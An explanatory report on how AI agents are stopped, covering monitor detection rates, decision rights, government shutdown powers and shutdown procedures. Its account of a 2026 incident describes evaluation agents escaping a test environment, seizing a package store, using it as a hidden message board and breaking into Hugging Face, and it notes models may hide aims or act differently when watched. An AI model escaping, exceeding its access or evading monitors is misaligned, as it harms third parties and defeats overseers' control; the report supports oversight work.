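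A better set of voters would use different kinds of evidence. The payment company could combine the register check, the bank's own comparison of account numbers and names, and a model that reads the invoice. The vote would still fail if all three relied on the same corrupted supplier record.

### Reactors, stock exchanges and trains

Gruetzemacher compares automatic stops in AI to systems such as nuclear shutdowns and stock trading halts. Railways in earthquake zones also use automatic stops. All three have long records of both necessary and unnecessary stops.

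**Nuclear reactors** shut down automatically when instruments detect a problem such as too high a neutron level or too little coolant flow. In a common design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The protection system cuts the current, and the rods fall into the core within about two to four seconds. A power failure also releases them, so the reactor can stop without a working signal. The average American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now has fewer than one. These counts include both justified and needless shutdowns. Operators achieved much of the reduction by investigating each shutdown and fixing its cause, which a company running AI agents could also do.

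**Stock and futures exchanges** use pauses to interrupt sudden price movements. On 6 May 2010, a widely traded US stock-index future fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software calculated that pending orders could set off a further cascade and paused trading in that future for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and the price soon began to recover, according to the joint report by the US market regulators. The pause did not cover individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their recent level, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

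Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares, which caused new problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some of these halts may have prolonged the disorder, because traders cannot easily price a fund while the shares it holds have stopped trading. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after an index fell 5% and closed the market after it fell 7%. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities suspended it. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the next halt.

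**Japanese railways** detect the fast, weak waves that arrive before an earthquake's most destructive shaking. These waves arrive about one second earlier for every eight kilometres from the source. In the earthquake of March 2011, a coastal seismometer triggered emergency braking on the Tohoku high-speed line about ten seconds before strong shaking reached it. No train carrying passengers derailed. In 2004 an earthquake struck much closer to another high-speed line and left only a few seconds. A train travelling at about 200 km/h derailed, although nobody on board was hurt.

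A high-speed train takes more than a minute to stop, so an earthquake alarm often comes too late for a complete halt, but braking still helps. A train that loses 2.5 km/h each second slows from 300 to 275 km/h in ten seconds and loses 16% of its kinetic energy. False alarms also occur. In August 2013, interference at a seabed sensor led Japan's weather agency to mistake a tiny tremor for a magnitude 7.8 earthquake, and railways halted trains across several regions.

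These systems act when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit, without having to establish the cause. Operators of AI agents can set similar limits on payments per second, files deleted per minute or money sent to unfamiliar accounts. But many harmful actions can't be recognised from such measurements, because the harm depends on what the user intended. Deleting 1,000 files may be a disaster or exactly what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

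Earthquakes do not react to sensors, but traders respond to trading halts, and AI systems may behave differently when they detect monitoring. AI also lacks the long records that exist for reactors, because changing an agent's model can make its earlier false-alarm rate out of date.

The five-second pause in 2010 could work because the danger came from traders and programs reacting to one another. Gruetzemacher recommends quick-reset stops for this kind of accidental failure. Such a short pause would not help the payment company, because its stop has to last until someone has fixed the fault.

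### How much AI monitors catch

Published detection rates for AI monitors vary widely with the test. The table compares four tests of Claude Code's blocking check. The first three come from Anthropic, and the fourth is an outside test described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real sessions by Anthropic staff | 17% | 0.4% |
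| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% | Not given |
| Synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not given |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |

The 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Staff had refused those actions or someone had flagged them later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. The 7% comes from attacks by the AI safety company Apollo Research, and Anthropic says it should not be taken as the miss rate in real use. In the outside test, permitted and forbidden targets were deliberately close together, which helps explain the 81%. None of these figures would transfer safely to paying invoices, so an operator choosing a threshold needs rates from its own agents' work.

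Anthropic also compared the automatic check with people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the check blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell as sessions went on, to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment and had little to lose, so engineers protecting their own systems might do better. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

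The study's counts also show that a person and a model can miss the same things. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the automatic check blocked, but only 5% of those it let through (6 of 116). Having them review commands after the automatic check would therefore have helped less than their overall refusal rate suggests.

When harm is rare, even a check with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a check misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it would block 83 dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks would be correct. Staff who review these alarms may come to expect them to be false. In a related case, Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

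OpenAI has published less about detection rates, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a detector that inspects a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces, and passes suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated reviewers. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers, and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. That would be much faster than in the Hugging Face intrusion of 11–13 July 2026, which OpenAI began to detect on 19 July.

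Some monitors also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The advantage may not last as models change. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship model, reveals less about misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models.

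An imperfect monitor can still be useful against continuing harm. If the payment company's check caught only half of the misdirected payments, so that flags rose to 10% instead of 20%, a CUSUM test set for that rate would raise the alarm after about 136 payments, or 14 seconds. The average loss before the alarm would be $13,600 instead of $4,600. But the test works only if the monitor catches some of the fault's effects. Anthropic's monitoring missed half of the simulated attacks in all ten runs. If a monitor similarly misses every payment of a certain kind, the score never rises and the payments continue until something else stops them.

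## Who may stop a system, and how fast they decide

If nothing stops the system automatically, a fault keeps doing harm until a person decides to stop it. That decision can take longer than all the technical steps of a shutdown combined, because someone has to receive the alarm, believe it and have permission to act. An operator can settle most of this in advance.

### Decision rights and defaults

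The invented payment company might divide its decisions like this.

| Decision | Who may make it | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one suspicious payment | The monitor | The payment stays on hold |
| Pause all 200 agents | Either of two people on call | The agents pause after 60 seconds |
| Close the whole payment system, including payments that staff make by hand | The finance director or a named deputy | The system stays open, with the agents paused |
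| Restart the agents | Two people together, one from outside the payments team | The agents stay paused |

Only senior staff at the company may order the widest stop, because a needless stop does more damage when it covers more of the system. The company makes restarting harder than stopping because a needless pause only delays payments, while restarting faulty software sends money to the wrong place again.

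Letting either of two people pause the agents is faster than requiring both to agree. If each has a 90% chance of answering a page within five minutes, independently of the other, there is a 99% chance that at least one answers in time, but only an 81% chance that both do.

Engineers with formal permission to pause a system may still hesitate to do it. Managers will ask about the disruption if the service turns out to be healthy, and engineers usually hear no more about a doubtful alarm they let pass. The company can promise not to penalise needless pauses made in good faith. It can also make pausing the default, so that anyone who wants to keep the agents running has to give a reason.

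Whether pausing is the right default depends on three quantities: the probability p that the alarm is genuine, the rate of harm h if it is, and the cost c of each second of a pause. Pausing while staff investigate is cheaper when:

p × h > c

The length of the investigation doesn't affect whether to pause, because the costs of pausing and of continuing both grow in proportion to it. If a pause costs the payment company $10 a second in late fees and staff time, and the account-number fault misdirects $1,000 a second, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds 1%. If the chance is 10% and the check takes half an hour, leaving the agents running costs $180,000 on average, and pausing them costs $18,000. For a service with the same potential loss but a pause cost of $600 a second, the chance would have to exceed 60%.

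The formula applies only to continuing harm. Against one-act harm, the default has to take effect at once.

The default matters most when nobody answers an alarm. Suppose one goes off at night and the first person sees it eight hours later. If the alarm is genuine and the agents keep running, the company loses $28.8 million. If they pause after a minute, it loses $60,000 to the fault and about $287,000 to the delay. Pausing for a false alarm would also cost about $287,000, so the company has to keep false alarms rare, or staff will start switching the default off.

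### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion gives enough dates to reconstruct what staff knew and what they decided.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of disallowed internet access | Agents' unauthorised activity continues into June |
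| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity inside the research network, and responders trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advise that stopping the evaluation is not required |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of the shared package store, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | Staff take the store offline, revoke the agents' credentials and start a rebuild |
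| 7 July | The rebuilt store is running | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI does not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A third alert comes at 12:03 UTC | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37 UTC |
| 20 July | Investigators find evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, blocks the evaluation and cuts network access |

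Measured from the June alert, the warning time before the intrusion was about 14 days and the response time was about 23 days, a margin of −9 days. That warning time puts the failure in the "days" row of the grid.

In June, OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm, and responders found the right evaluation and recognised that its agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a route into the network. The decision to let the evaluation continue was a failure that a better monitor would not have prevented. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasises that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and that the company learned of the breach only a week after it happened. That is a fair criticism of the monitoring in July, but not in June.

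The advice may have seemed reasonable at the time. The evaluation asked agents to find and exploit security flaws, so staff could have taken suspicious network activity as a sign that the test was working. Stopping would also have delayed the research. OpenAI acknowledges that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

The breadth of a stop can matter as much as its speed. Ending one run on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI could still have started others and the July agents got out through a different weakness. Pausing every similar evaluation until someone could explain the message board would have had a better chance.

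On 5 July, responders opened an incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt store online less than five and a half hours later. But the evaluations resumed before anyone had dealt with the behaviour of the agents that had attacked the store, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the public internet again.

OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at this point that the message board existed, or how significant it was. Responders had found it eight days earlier. Someone who is told only that a server has failed may simply repair it, so whoever approves a restart also needs to see the earlier alerts.

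Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, but it could defend only its own systems. OpenAI could have stopped the agents but didn't know they were responsible. Even on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops, while the agents extended their access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI then widened the stop over several days. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of research models, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model at issue.

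### OpenAI's paging and pause rule

Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI set out on 18 August, its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour if it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to decide. They may end the experiment at once, and OpenAI expects them to pause it unless they can conclusively show within that time that the alarm is false.

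The monitoring behind this rule is mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for evaluations involving tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the intrusion. OpenAI extended it to all tool use by Astra after deciding on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

If the payment company adopted the same limits, its response could take an hour:

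response time = up to 30 minutes for the alert + up to 30 minutes for the decision

At $1,000 a second, the account-number fault would misdirect about $3.6 million in that hour, the same amount as in the slowest case above. Cutting either half of the hour to one minute would reduce that amount by about $1.7 million. An hour would have been fast enough in June, when OpenAI's staff had two weeks.

The hour also depends on the alert meeting its target and on somebody answering it. As of August, the rule still required a person to order the pause. OpenAI was working on infrastructure to end an evaluation automatically if the people paged did not respond within a short time. Until automatic termination is running, an evaluation continues if nobody answers the page. OpenAI was also developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the whole company by workload, agent or type of evaluation.

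The rule's main improvement is to reverse the burden of proof. On 27 June the alert was genuine and responders had traced its source, so under the new rule they would have had no grounds for letting the evaluation continue. But people still have to judge what counts as a false alarm. Staff who thought the activity was normal for a hacking test could have dismissed the alert as false, and the rule would have allowed them to continue the evaluation.

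OpenAI estimates in retrospect that its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the breach. Even if that is right, an earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had ordered a stop. The monitors also rely partly on the model's written reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their aims in that reasoning, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

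The technical report also promises a protocol for misbehaving models. It will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams take part, and who decides whether to pause, isolate systems, notify outsiders or restart. Naming who approves a restart would address the mistakes of both 27 June and 7 July.

### A model withdrawn within a day

A government may step in if it believes a company will not stop a system itself. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use about a day after it received a complaint.

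Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos, on 9 June. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in the company, told officials it had found a way around the safeguards. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government telephoned at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The source said the caller cited a national security threat but gave no details.

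The models stayed online past that deadline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the phone call and more than four and a half hours after the written directive.

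The 90-minute limit is therefore a reported phone demand that may not have appeared in the legal order. A reconstruction published on 18 June (Fortune, 2026) also places the deadline before the export controls. The government has not published the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act and that the government issued the order reluctantly, as Fortune (2026) reported on 14 June. Officials told Axios they had spent hours trying to persuade the company. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company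 Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, a few days after letting some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The government took about a day to impose the stop and 18 days to lift it. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that officials had spent the time analysing and approving Fable with Anthropic, so the reversal doesn't show that the order was a mistake. But a company facing such an order has to plan for weeks without the model, even if the order turns out to be unjustified.

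### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a specific legal power to order a shutdown. It would cover AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices, if the company offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down.

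The secretary of homeland security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
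- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill classes as loss of control.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. When writing the rules for companies, the department would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures: slowing the system, disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. These measures could apply on evidence of a credible risk, whereas an emergency order would require an incident that has already happened.

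A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. Courts could review the order later. Defying the order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations.

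These periods are too long for most of the failures described so far. At $1,000 a second, the account-number fault would take almost 28 hours to cause $100 million in damage. The power would be more useful against a company that knows its system is causing serious harm and refuses to turn it off. Government can also learn of an incident from other sources, so it can issue an order before it receives the company's 15-day report.

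The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face intrusion and the Anthropic case, but it is doubtful that the bill would cover either. All four kinds of incident that trigger it must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the intrusion began in a test of models, including an unreleased one. A lawyer could argue that an attack on another company's live systems is no longer a structured test. The bill's draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so its drafters probably did not have this case in mind. In the Anthropic case, officials feared that people might misuse the model, and a way around its safeguards is not one of the four triggers.

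On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. His prospects may improve after that, because he joins the House leadership and Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters made AI a higher political priority but that the new majority's plans are still unclear.

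### Other legal powers

The FRONTIER Act, another bill in the House, would let the government act earlier, before any harm occurred. It would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary would have to rely on a prediction that the company might dispute. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was in the Energy and Commerce Committee and that one lead sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. The other outlined changes on 19 November but had not published new text a week later.

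Senator Bernie Sanders announced plans in September for a permanent ban on developing or deploying "superintelligence". WLRN listed the proposal among bills that members had not yet formally introduced. A ban would not require anyone to decide quickly in an emergency, but regulators would have to judge whether a system would be superintelligent before it was built.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves the decision to stop a high-risk AI system to the people who supervise it. Providers must design these systems so that a supervisor can bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. Supervisors must also be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The article sets no time limit for stopping a system, so a supervisor could take an hour to press a working stop button. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026,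 the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that focusing on the most expensive models could give a false sense of security. The state's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, instead requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials get an earlier warning under the 24-hour rule than they would under the Kill Switch Act, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models.

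In the UK, MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers close data centres or switch off AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises. Ministers would give as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge a decision in the High Court. Notice protects operators from a hasty order, but in a fast emergency it also takes up some of the time available to prevent harm.

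The government rejected the idea in September, after Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports a spokesperson as saying that blocking access to models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good argument about models that run abroad, but it is weaker against Sobel's proposal, which concerns equipment in Britain.

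On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products. Inspection could reveal a danger earlier, but someone would still need the authority to stop the system.

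| Power or duty | Who would decide to stop | When it applies | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June | Commerce Department | On a suspected security threat | Lifted for both models on 30 June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | After a covered incident | In committee on 26 November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | On an imminent catastrophic risk | No revised text by 26 November 2026 |
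| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's human supervisors | While a high-risk system is in use | In law, with duties from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Sobel amendment, UK | Secretary of state | On a catastrophic risk | Government opposed such a power in September 2026 |
| SB 1047, California | The developer | During training and use | Vetoed in 2024 |

None of these measures would produce an order within seconds. Governments can require companies to build a fast way to stop a system and can punish those that refuse to use it, but the operator's own staff or software has to make the first decision.

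### Should people make the decision at all?

The first argument for leaving people out of the decision is that they take time to make it. If a person spends two minutes reading an alert, the account-number fault misdirects $120,000 in that time, even if the person then decides correctly. People are also reluctant to stop work that matters to them. OpenAI said that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Someone deciding whether to halt an experiment knows that stopping will bring similar expense and delay, while the harm may never happen. Software with a fixed rule applies it regardless of deadlines.

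Its opponents point first to needless stops, which are tolerable if the system handles invoices but could kill people if it runs a hospital ward. They also worry about misuse, since anyone who can fake the conditions that trigger a stop can shut down the service. At $10 a second, a day's pause would cost the payment company $864,000, which might be enough to tempt an extortionist. The company can make this harder by requiring evidence from several sources, though this may delay the stop.

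A government can also use its power to stop a system to pressure companies. One person familiar with the June order told Axios that it had created "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not want to defy the White House. The Kill Switch Act provides some protection by requiring a report to Congress and allowing judicial review, but both would come after the shutdown.

Accountability is harder to settle. Investigators can ask a person who wrongly let a system run to explain the decision, but when an automatic stop wrongly fails to trigger, the employee who chose its threshold may have left years before. An operator can avoid this by giving every automatic stop a named owner, who approves the trigger and reviews each use. But people are not always accountable for their decisions either. Months after the June order, outsiders still could not read the directive that had cut off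 users' access to two models.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the operator treats a short pause and a long shutdown as separate decisions. Software can pause the payment agents within seconds, because the company can later resume payments and make up most of the delay. People can then decide whether to extend the pause, widen it or restart the agents. This separation doesn't work if even a brief stop would do serious damage within the first minute. The operator of such a system needs either a safe state that keeps the essential service running or a person who is already watching when the alarm comes.

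## Carrying out a shutdown

After a person or an automatic trigger orders a stop, the operator has to decide how much to stop and in what order. A narrow stop may miss part of the fault, while a wide one interrupts work that is running properly. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advises companies to settle this beforehand in a single decision tree that covers what they can isolate without breaking live services and the consequences of doing nothing.

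### Levels of shutdown

An operator can halt anything from one action to a whole data centre. The speeds below are rough guides.

| Level | What it stops | How quickly | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | A single payment or deletion | Milliseconds, if the action has to pass a check first | That action |
| A session | An agent's current task | Seconds, though actions under way may finish | The task and any unsaved work |
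| An agent | Everything the agent does itself | Seconds | All its tasks, but not work it has handed on |
| Credentials | Every action that needs them | Seconds, or longer where a service relies on stored permissions | Anything else that uses the same credentials |
| A group of agents | All agents of one type, task or version | Seconds to minutes, depending on the operator's records | Sound agents in the group and services that rely on them |
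| A model | All output from that model | Seconds for one operator's connection, possibly hours for every user's | Every product that depends on the model |
| A data centre | All computing on the site | Minutes to hours | Unrelated customers and services |

When staff don't know how far a fault has spread, stopping more than necessary at first can be cheaper. In the invented payment company, staff might believe that the account-number fault probably affects only 20 of the 200 agents, but has a 10% chance of affecting them all. If they stop only the 20 and are wrong, the other 180 misdirect $900 a second. If nobody notices for a minute, the expected cost is $5,400. Pausing the other 180 costs $9 a second in delays, so the wider stop is cheaper if staff can find out which agents are affected in under ten minutes.

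It can be hard to define which group of agents to stop when agents share helpers. The payment agents might use an address-checking agent that also serves payroll. Stopping every agent that works under the payment agents would halt payroll too, while stopping only the payment department's own agents could miss a task running in another company's system. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing one delegation at a time, so that a shared agent keeps working if someone else has also authorised it.

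Cutting the power at one site may not stop the workloads running there, because data centres have backup systems to save them during an outage, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) points out.

### Payments that leave after the agents stop

In the invented service, the payment tool holds each prepared payment for about ten seconds before sending it, so its queue normally contains about 100 payments. The bank then takes two seconds to process each payment. The table shows where the payments are when staff stop all 200 agents, five seconds after the tool sends the first payment.

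| Position of the payments | Number | Misdirected | If staff stop only the agents | If staff also block the payment tool |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| The bank has completed them | 30 | 6 | No change | No change |
| The bank is processing them | 20 | 4 | The bank completes them | The bank completes them |
| They are waiting in the payment tool | 100 | 20 | They leave over the next ten seconds | The tool holds them |

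If only the agents are stopped, the company loses another $10,000, twice what it had already lost. The harm ends at second 15 instead of second 5, so the response time is 13 seconds instead of 3.

Neither stop cancels the payments already at the bank. The company would have to ask the bank to hold them, and a request that took longer than two seconds would arrive too late. Recovering completed payments is part of the later repair.

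If the connection fails after an agent sends a payment instruction but before the bank replies, the company's own records won't show whether the bank paid. If the agent tries again after a restart, it could pay the supplier twice. A unique reference on each payment prevents this if the bank rejects repeated references.

### Stop controls that leave work running

Commonly used agent software has similar gaps. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls of six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five of the frameworks can hold an action for a person's approval. In all five, if an agent started a second action alongside the one awaiting approval, the second took effect during the pause, so a person who then rejected the plan was too late to prevent it.

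All six frameworks also let some actions finish after reporting that they had been cancelled. Whether an action finished often depended on details that an operator would not see. In Python, for example, some tools stopped cleanly in one mode but completed their action when they ran on a separate thread. In both versions of LangGraph, an action taken before an approval pause could happen again when the agent resumed, so a supplier might be paid twice.

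Khan also ran real models on the unmodified software, and an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The tasks gave models a chance to start two actions together. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the 215 runs are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that checks every action before it takes effect. It blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. Khan both built and tested the tool. SoundGate cannot stop an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

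Signs that a shutdown has worked can also be misleading. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and detects that the agent's process has exited. But a queue elsewhere has already accepted a message from the agent, and another program can still act on it.

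Zhu and Wang would therefore put a fence at the service that carries out the action, so that the service refuses anything that depends on the withdrawn authority. In their small set of tests, a scheduled action went through in two runs that relied on cancellation and in a third that withdrew authority at its source but had no fence. In the runs with a fence, the service rejected the action.

### An order of operations

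For the payment company, a workable order is:

1. **Block new actions.** The payment tool stops sending instructions to the bank. This comes first because it ends the loss even if the agents keep working.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The company withdraws the agents' banking keys in case they have another route to the bank. It also has to withdraw any credentials that agents have passed to helpers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes issuing these in a chain, so that revoking one invalidates every credential derived from it.
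3. **Cut the link between the agents and the model.** The NCSC advises organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may require more than stopping the AI process, as Turner reports. It recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the infrastructure running their model. Scripts that the agents have already started may continue.
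4. **Deal with work in progress.** Staff cancel scheduled and delegated tasks, and keep the 100 prepared payments on hold until someone has checked each account number.
5. **Preserve records.** Staff copy the queue, the agents' memory and the logs before they delete anything. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise puts quarantine, and a record of where unsafe data came from and spread, before deletion.
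6. **Confirm that activity has ended.** Someone outside the payments team asks the bank for the time of the last instruction it received, and looks for running programs, pending tasks and working credentials.

The third step is easier if the agents and the model run on separate systems, which the NCSC also recommends where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Some systems need preparation before the first step. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. Stopping the agent would start the task, so the operator has to disable the task beforehand. If the service has to keep running, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. Lu's procedure is for tests of AI systems, but a live service can have the same dependencies.

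The procedure depends on a record of what each agent has started or delegated, kept where agents can't change it. Lu warns that if the record is incomplete, the operator may have to interrupt unrelated tasks too. Some changes an agent makes can also remain after it is ended. By the time staff took OpenAI's package store offline on 5 July, agents had created a lasting user account in it and installed plug-ins that could run commands, according to OpenAI. Ending the agents would have removed neither. OpenAI preserved the storage before rebuilding the store.

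Confirmation should not delay an urgent stop, so Lu would wait until after the stop to check what is still running. Zhu and Wang allow three results: stopped, not stopped and indeterminate. Missing evidence counts as indeterminate, however long the operator waits. If the bank took an hour to give the payment company the time of the last instruction, the agents would stay paused for that hour.

A stopped agent may also keep its registration and its trusted status with other services. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this a "dormant but persistent threat" if an attacker has compromised the agent. If the agent will return to work after a repair, revocation is enough. Otherwise, the operator should permanently remove its identity and permissions.

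### Safe states

The payment service has an obvious safe state, in which the agents pause, the payment queue stays on hold and staff can still read the invoices. Suppliers get their money late, which costs the company some fees. But a vehicle, a chemical plant or a patient may be in more danger after a sudden stop than before it.

The right safe state depends on the situation. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path. The driverless car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally safer than blocking a lane, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

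Operators of a chemical plant can often switch off an AI controller without stopping the process. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control a distillation column for 35 days. If such a system goes wrong, operators can return control to conventional software that holds temperatures and flows steady. Chemical plants also commonly have a separate safety system that shuts equipment down when pressure or temperature passes a limit, whether or not the AI is working.

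In patient care, a safe state may stay safe only briefly, so a person must be able to take over before it becomes unsafe. If an AI system adjusts the dose of a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, cutting the dose to zero could kill the patient. The pump could instead continue at the last dose a clinician approved and alert a nurse. But that dose may soon be wrong, so the nurse has to arrive before the patient's condition changes much.

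The UN regulation on automated lane keeping sets a similar interval for cars. After a car signals its driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, though it may act sooner after a severe fault.

### Simpler software and trained people

The payment company could fall back on a conventional program that pays an invoice only if it matches a purchase order and an account in the supplier register. This might handle 70% of invoices. The program must not use the faulty agent software, and it would be no help if the register were wrong.

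If 20 staff each make a payment every two minutes, they can make 4,800 in an eight-hour day, about 0.6% of the usual 864,000. The company therefore needs a list of suppliers to pay first, such as small firms that would struggle to pay wages without the money.

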